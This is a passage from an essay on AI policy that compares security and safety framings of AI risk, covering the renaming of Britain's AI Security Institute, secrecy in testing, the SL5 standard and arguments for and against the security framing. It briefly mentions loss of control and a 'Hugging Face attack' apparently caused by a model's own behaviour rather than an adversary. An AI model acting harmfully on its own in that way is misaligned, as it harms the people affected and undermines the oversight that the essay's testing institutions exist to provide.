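The division is also not clear-cut, because unequal performance can itself be a security problem. Khlaaf and Myers West cite evidence that foundation models are less accurate in languages other than English, especially Arabic. They say Israeli forces nevertheless used such models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications when choosing targets in Gaza, where a mistranslation could help get a civilian killed. This could happen without any interference from an adversary, so testing only for attacks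 could miss the problem.

### The framing and governments' use of it

Some of these problems would arise wherever people used the security framing, while others depend on how a particular government applies it. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* supports this distinction, since it starts from the observation that the United States, the EU and China use similar language about AI threats but govern AI differently.

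Britain's decision to exclude discrimination from its AI institute's remit was mainly political. President Biden's 2023 order on AI included discriminatory output in its definition of red-teaming, and Britain could have kept bias in the remit whether the body was called the AI Safety Institute or the AI Security Institute. Still, classifying risks by the adversary behind them makes discrimination easier to drop, because a minister can say that it belongs elsewhere.

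Governments and companies also contribute more to secrecy and racing than security methods do. AISI publishes results from its hacking tests, whereas the White House told AISI's American counterpart to stop publishing. Security researchers have spent decades developing rules for telling the public about flaws. Classified work always involves some secrecy, but officials decide how much other work to keep secret.

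The decline in safety standards that Khlaaf and Myers West describe comes mostly from people who use competition as a reason to hurry. The engineers drafting the SL5 standard use the same competition to justify strict and expensive protections. The security framing itself contributes in one way, because people who habitually plan for the worst attacker have no obvious point at which to call a system safe enough.

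The objection about unprompted harm most directly challenges the security framing. A government that began with a list of adversaries would have had trouble predicting the Hugging Face attack. It could add the model to the list, as the SL5 draft does, but it would still need people who study how training shapes a model's behaviour.

### The case for the security framing

Megan Stifel of the Institute for Security and Technology argues for using the cybersecurity community's decades of experience and being honest about what hasn't worked. In *Securing the Frontier*, she includes loss of control among the concerns that need preparation, alongside cyberattacks and national security. She also thinks companies have had too little incentive to build in security from the start, a problem security professionals know well from ordinary software.

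Treating AI risk as a security problem can also bring money and authority to work that isn't obviously about security. Britain's alignment fund, for example, grew after the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, though it might have grown anyway. Closer ties with security agencies also give testers access to classified knowledge.

Political support may be the strongest reason to treat AI risk as a security problem. In February 2025, the US vice-president, JD Vance, said the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". A few days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American institute dropped "safety" from its name later that year, but both kept testing for dangerous abilities. Officials who dismissed AI safety were willing to fund much of the same work when it concerned hackers and weapons.

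Anatol Lieven made a similar case about climate change in 2020. He wanted governments to treat it as a security issue partly because more military officers would then speak about it, and conservatives tend to respect them. He also accepted that security language can lead states to overreact, as he thought they had in the war on terror.

Khlaaf and Myers West draw a different lesson from Vance's speech. Vance went on to say that the future would be won by building, and gave reliable power plants as an example. They point out that power plants are reliable because of safety engineering. Khlaaf and Myers West think politicians can dismiss safety because AI developers have attached the word to speculative dangers. They want to restore its older meaning.
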